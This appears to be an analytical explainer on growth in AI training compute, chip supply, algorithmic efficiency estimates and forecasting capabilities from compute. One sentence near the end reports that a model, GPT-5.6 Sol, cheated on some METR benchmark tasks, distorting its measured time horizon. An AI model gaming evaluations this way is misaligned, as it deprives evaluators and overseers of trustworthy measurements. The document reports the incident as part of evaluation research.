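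If a company discloses nothing that helps estimate a model's training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's test scores. It fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. A model trained with better methods would seem to have used more compute than it did, so the comparison should include only models of similar efficiency. Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are derived from scores.

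Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run.

Random errors of this size mostly cancel out in a trend that covers dozens of models and a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but errors in the same direction can bias it. If every estimate at the end of a five-year period were three times too high, growth that looked fivefold a year would actually be fourfold.

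### The record so far

OpenAI's 2018 study found tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered a longer period and more models. It found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, in line with how fast computer chips improved. Compute then doubled about every six months as deep learning spread. In late 2015, companies also began training a separate group of models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time.

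| Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Notable models | about 1.5× | 20 months |
| 2012 to 2018 | Largest runs, in OpenAI's study | about 10× | 3.5 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Notable models | about 4× | 6 months |
| From 2018 | Ten largest models at each time | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| From 2020 | Five largest language models at each time | 5× | 5.2 months |

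OpenAI's rate came from record-setting runs over a few years, and it didn't last. If it had continued, the largest run in July 2025 would have used nearly 10³¹ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The later estimates agree much more closely. In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five per year, whether it looked at all notable models, the largest models, language models or the top models of leading companies. Its current estimate is a factor of 5 per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

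The figure is less certain for the most recent models. In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models since early 2025. Fivefold growth therefore describes 2020 to mid-2025 well, but public evidence can't show whether it has continued.

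### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, running longer or using faster chips. Epoch AI measured all three trends for the ten largest models at each point in time since 2018. Because the three growth rates multiply, the table compares their contributions using logarithms, which add. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

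| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.344 | 27% |

This is the source of Epoch AI's statement that longer runs account for about a third of the growth. Its newer figures imply a smaller share. Epoch AI finds that runs of the largest language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and

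ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.336 / 1.609 = 21%

or about a fifth. Part of the gap comes from the denominator. The three rates in the table multiply to only 3.65, while the same analysis measured total growth of 4.17. Measured against 4.17, the share of longer runs is 30%, and against the current figure of 5 it is 26%. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of models, because run length grew 1.53-fold in the older set and 1.4-fold in the newer one.

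The three rates multiply to less than the total because each comes from a somewhat different set of models, as Epoch AI doesn't know the chip type, chip count and training duration for every model. Among models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the measured total. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models have data on it.

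The smaller share matters for forecasts because run length will probably stop growing around 2027. If everything else continued, growth would then fall from 5-fold to 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold, a year. The older figures give 4.17/1.53, or 2.7-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* got 3.2-fold by estimating how much compute each model's chips could have supplied in exactly one year, but only 19 models had enough data. To maintain fivefold growth, developers would have to add chips faster than before.

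Another way to break down the growth is to separate higher spending from cheaper computing. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth.

### The supply of chips in late 2026

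Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Supply has grown more slowly than training compute by every measure in this table.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× |
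| Record for computing capacity at one site | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of chips tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth will eventually slow to that rate.

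Performance per dollar has improved in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend measured over only three years depends heavily on the timing of one such jump.

The record for computing power at a single site may also grow more slowly from now on. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would raise the record from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months, a doubling time of almost 11 months, though another company could build a larger site first.

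Training speed doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to a cluster's capacity. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus, xAI's first large cluster, could have trained GPT-3 in under two hours instead of two weeks. But GPT-3's training took about 94,000 optimiser steps, so the cluster would have to complete each step in less than 0.08 seconds, with a batch of only 3.2 million tokens spread across all its chips.

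### Why a run can outgrow supply only for a time

The computing power used for the largest training run is the world's total supply, multiplied by one company's share of it, multiplied by the share of that company's chips used for the run. Total supply can keep growing, but neither share can exceed 100%.

The companies still have room to increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

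- OpenAI: 1.7 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

The total of 6.1 million was 38% to 51% of the world's working AI chips, depending on how long new chips take to install. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers.

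OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers together start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's total.

Final training runs use a small share of an AI company's compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. The final runs of released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's falls to about 12% without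 its video models, whose compute is hard to estimate. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher because chips used for experiments are idle more often.

If research uses half of a company's compute, and final training runs use a tenth of that half, then final runs use about 5% of the total. In 2025, Epoch AI used OpenAI's spending to estimate that the company's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. For final runs to grow fivefold a year, their share of that stock would have to rise 2.3-fold a year. Their share would reach 26% after two years, which is about half of all research compute. After three years it would reach 59%, which is more than research's entire share. Epoch AI therefore expected that companies could sustain fivefold growth for only one or two more years by moving chips to training.

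Final training runs can stop growing even when a company has more chips, because it may prefer to use the extra chips for something else. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Growth to 2030

Modest differences in the annual growth rate compound quickly. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it increases 125-fold in three years. At 3.6-fold a year it increases 46-fold, and at 2.5-fold a year it increases 16-fold. If spending stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, training compute would little more than triple in three years.

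Epoch AI has argued that this growth can continue until 2030. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits investment to $30 billion per cluster. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. Epoch AI first assumed higher investment in the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered it because the combined training runs would have needed an implausible amount of power.

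Spending has kept pace so far. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, where it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold a year at OpenAI. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that this still would not meet demand.

Lenders have also been willing to pay for chips in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Separate companies borrowed nearly $50 billion to buy the chips and build the data centres, and they repay the debt from lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Investors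 lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

Epoch AI based that conclusion on one company's deals, and the whole industry has become more dependent on borrowing. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

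Epoch AI has also published arguments for a slowdown. One is that investors want to see returns before they pay for a cluster ten times larger, and each tenfold increase takes longer to build than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. So far, construction has been faster than was assumed in this argument. In 2025, Epoch AI cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion. It now expects Hyperion to be the world's largest site by January 2028.

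In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) expects funding to limit growth later. Nesov estimates that training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and will cost about $140 billion in 2028. If the trend continued, they would cost $770 billion by 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take until about 2050.

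A reply to the essay puts the later rate at about 1.56-fold, because factories could still make more chips each year and chip makers could accept lower profits. Nesov answers that lower profits would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The forecast depends more on revenue. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. That growth makes a $140 billion system easier to pay for, but $770 billion would still be a very large increase.

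Physical supply could slow growth even if funding is available. In Epoch AI's comparison of limits for 2030, power was the first constraint on growth. According to the reply to Nesov, AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, and were taking up the spare capacity as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if total production does too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, it still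 doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies that spend the same amount every year keep adding better chips to the ones they have.

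## How is added hardware converted into effective compute?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. Better methods and data let a model reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, so a developer who doubles training FLOP and adopts a method that needs half as many has four times the effective compute. Forecasters use this measure to put hardware and software progress on one scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in investment and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

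The efficiency factor is the least certain of the three. Recent estimates run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Measuring the gain from a better method

Researchers measure the efficiency gain by choosing a level of performance and dividing the compute an older method needs to reach it by the compute a newer method needs. If the older method needs 10²¹ FLOP and the newer one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4.

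Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy performance target and a hard one. Early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods appear to improve efficiency less.

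### The 2024 estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of these came with enough information to use. Instead of retraining the models, they added growth terms to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

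loss = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each token. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

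The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses roughly this range.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, while physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since no comparison in their data shows a gain that large. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

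The formula assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimate, since developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use more data, the formula attributes some of the effect of better methods to data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if they use less. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the formula's estimate ranged from 16.5%, when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, to 93%, when it was −0.5.

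Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit put the exponent β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Since the estimated rate is inversely proportional to β, it could be nine times too high. Correcting it would cut the gain from 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons.

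### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers mostly replaced the loss with scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one capability scale, which made it possible to compare models with no test in common. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used 809 models and a single test, MMLU-Pro, to separate methods that the whole field shares from the advantages of particular companies. Shared methods raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the study's first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year.

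The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. This catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Compute estimates usually leave out the larger model's training, so the small model looks extremely efficient. Developers can't use this method to surpass the best existing model.

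In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained small models to avoid the problems of historical records. They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is a third of the product of the separate gains.

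Other estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to run a trained model falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put this efficiency gain at about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined a similar figure with three estimates of efficiency gains in training to study AI systems that do AI research. The compute needed to run each copy of such a system determines how many can work at once.

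| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at levels already reached | 16–60× | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined test scores | 6× | 2–50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, one test | 3.5× | – |
| Patel and Han | Small models, retrained | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
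| Tadepalli | Mixture of running and training | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The narrow range for Patel and Han covers only the noise in their own experiment, not uncertainty from the choice of recipes or tests, or from how the gain changes in larger runs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews this literature. Anson Ho, who wrote it and led the 2024 study, now gives a wider interval for that study, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The records are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year.

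### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained three kinds of language model with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters: an LSTM, a Transformer with early components and a modern Transformer. They also removed or replaced components, such as the optimiser and the method of encoding word positions, one at a time.

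Most components gave less than a twofold gain. In small models, all the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold. The total was still below 100-fold after adding published estimates for other innovations.

The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, however. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves for the loss above its minimum were

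Transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ compute^(−0.067)

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute raises its advantage by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They then added the gain from dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. They calculated this gain from published formulas and assumed that developers had previously followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, though it is uncertain whether developers did.

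| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

The total for 2012 to 2023 is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, though that estimate covers 2014 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

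A single yearly multiplier hides this difference. Suppose a developer switched to Transformers in 2017 and then only trained larger ones. Its efficiency would seem to improve every year relative to LSTMs, although its method never changed. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, mixture-of-experts Transformers grow along the historical trend in compute. Their efficiency gain rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers.

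Multiplying hardware growth by efficiency growth therefore assumes that the efficiency gains would have come without the larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the opposite extreme with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 4 and T is 2, capability is 4. Raising A to 8 changes nothing until T grows too. The usual formula, A × T, would show capability doubling from 8 to 16.

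### How strong is the case for scale dependence?

The largest weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

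Epoch AI accepts that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress but doubts that it explains all of it. Models have improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data or post-training. Patel and Han's results also suggest that data matters a lot, at least for small models. They expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of uneven quality.

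Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence. They counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but other studies found gains that grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in another. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought calculates that if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

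This doesn't show how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing now. Larger runs may make possible innovations that researchers haven't yet explored, so past gains at a small scale could overstate or understate that rate.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size, so giving three exact multipliers would imply more precision than anyone has. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth should probably also assume slower efficiency growth.

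### A worked conversion from chips to effective compute

The simple multiplication also ignores losses from parallel training. For illustration, suppose a developer gets four times as many chips, keeps the same deadline and plans to double both the model and the data. Doubling the batch would keep the number of optimiser steps the same, but the critical batch size grows only as the 0.47 power of the data, or 1.39-fold, so on the time–compute curve the run needs more data above the minimum.

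| Quantity | Old run | New run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 4 | 4× |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 0.875× |
| FLOP completed by the deadline | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5× |
| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.44× |
| Data needed ÷ minimum data | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.07× |
| Useful compute | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3× |

The last row comes from

4 × (35/40) ÷ (1.29/1.20) = 3.3

Doubling both the model and the data takes four times the useful compute, so the planned run would take about 23% longer than the schedule allows. To finish on time, the developer can make the model and the data set each only about 1.8 times as large. If utilisation and the batch limit changed in the same proportions over two more fourfold increases in chips, 64 times the chips would give only about 32 times the useful compute.

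Better methods then multiply this 3.3-fold increase. If the new run starts a year later, it has about 5 times the effective compute of the old run at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57, about 10 times if methods improve threefold, and 33 times if they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses. For a single expansion, uncertainty about the gain from better methods therefore matters much more than the loss from parallel training.

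Analysts have to avoid counting the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and whose engineers then restore it to 60%. If an analyst counts the new chips at 60% utilisation, that count already includes the engineers' gain, so also treating it as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms would count it again.

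Falling prices can cause the same confusion. Matching GPT-2's performance cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold drop. The essay roughly attributes the drop to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning methods (5×), faster software (2.5×) and better data (8×). Only better learning methods and better data reduce the FLOP needed, so the efficiency gain would be 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

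### What a FLOP count leaves out

Effective compute counts every FLOP equally, whether it can run in parallel with others or must run after them. Two training methods with the same efficiency can therefore differ in the largest training run they allow.

Suppose methods A and B need the same number of FLOP to reach any given loss, but B can use batches twice as large without wasting more data. In a small test that finishes in a day, B has no measurable efficiency gain. Near the latency wall, B allows a run four times larger, because by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula the largest run possible by a deadline grows with the square of the batch size. If the loss above its minimum falls as compute to the power −0.093, as in the small Transformers above, that part of the loss is about 12% lower for B's best model than for A's. Because B doesn't reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, its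 whole contribution would appear as growth in hardware in an account of effective compute.

The advantage matters only when time limits the training run. A developer who can't afford the larger run gains at most an earlier finish from B. The largest known runs are still well below the estimated latency wall.

The same omission affects estimates of past progress. The 352-fold gain from Transformers compares only FLOP, so it leaves out that an LSTM also has to process each text in order. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping large runs stable, saving memory or reducing the movement of data. Gundlach and colleagues note that their measure misses both FlashAttention, which computes attention faster without reducing the FLOP, and improvements in parallel training.

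Some useful methods increase the total FLOP count. The parallel scan, for example, can process a long text much faster despite the added arithmetic.

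## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts a model's loss well, but it predicts the score on any single task much less reliably. A forecast of abilities from compute assumes that more compute lowers the loss, that a lower loss raises scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and that higher scores mean the model can do more real work. Scaling laws support the link from compute to loss, though only for one training recipe at a time. The link from scores to real work has the least evidence.

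### How a steady fall in loss becomes a jump in scores

The loss averages over every token, while a benchmark usually scores whole answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

Scores also have a floor and a ceiling, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. In this invented example, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, and the score depends on the loss as follows:

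log odds of a correct answer = 15 × (2.5 − loss)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Training compute | Loss | Log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3.0 | −7.5 | 0.06% |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.8 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 | 4.5 | 99% |

A researcher who tested only the models with 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would see a jump from 1% to 82%. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size "emergent". Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump when a study has only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

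The log odds rise in a straight line, so in principle a forecaster can extend it from weak models to strong ones. This is hardest while scores are still near zero. On a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models in the table would probably get none or one right, which would give little indication of where scores begin to rise steeply.

### Predicting scores from compute, and from other scores

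Early in 2024, Owen fitted a line of this kind to published models:

log odds of an error ≈ a + b × log(training compute)

Ruan and colleagues note that Owen pooled models from different developers, even though some models gain more ability than others from the same compute. Owen's method therefore predicts the same score for any two models with equal training compute, no matter how much their data and methods differ.

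Ruan and colleagues tried to get around this by adding a step between compute and scores:

1. They collected the scores of 77 open models on eight common benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way.
2. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. One general factor captured nearly 80% of the variation, and adding a reasoning factor and a programming factor brought the total to about 97%.
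3. They checked that the general factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family. The line explained over 90% of the variation.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a harder task from the three factors.

The two fitted relationships are

ability factors ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

log odds of an error ≈ β × ability factors + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share β and α for a given task.

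To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the predictions were accurate even when the smaller models did little better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone had much larger errors. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks from models that scored over 10 percentage points lower.

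The team published its formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions remained accurate. The check only covered models released up to 1 September 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that month, so it didn't test whether the formulas also work for these models, which are trained differently.

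The method also needs benchmark scores from an existing model. To forecast an untrained model's abilities from its compute, someone would have to guess θ and ν for a family that doesn't exist yet, so uncertainty about future efficiency gains remains in the forecast.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so no single test can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed for their estimate of efficiency gains. It assumes that

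expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score 88%. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

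Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. Epoch AI's published index adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was fitted to these same scores, so the figures probably overstate how well it predicts new ones. A single number also misses differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

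Compute comes in only afterwards, through a second formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. With the average of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With the separate estimates for each generation, it adds between 0.28 and 0.46 units.

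Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the best models up to September 2024 and found that extending it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

An index score of 150 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a more concrete measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

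1. Skilled programmers and other specialists attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve, log odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length).
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours, and its log odds of success fall by b = 0.7 each time task length doubles. An 80% success rate corresponds to log odds of 1.39, which the model reaches when task length is halved about twice, so its 80% horizon is about 30 minutes.

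The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since many people or copies of a model could do them in parallel.

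| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated them in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. METR corrected a fitting error in March, so its current values may differ slightly. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos figure comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

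METR's test can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its tasks are that long. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

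The estimated pace of growth depends on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

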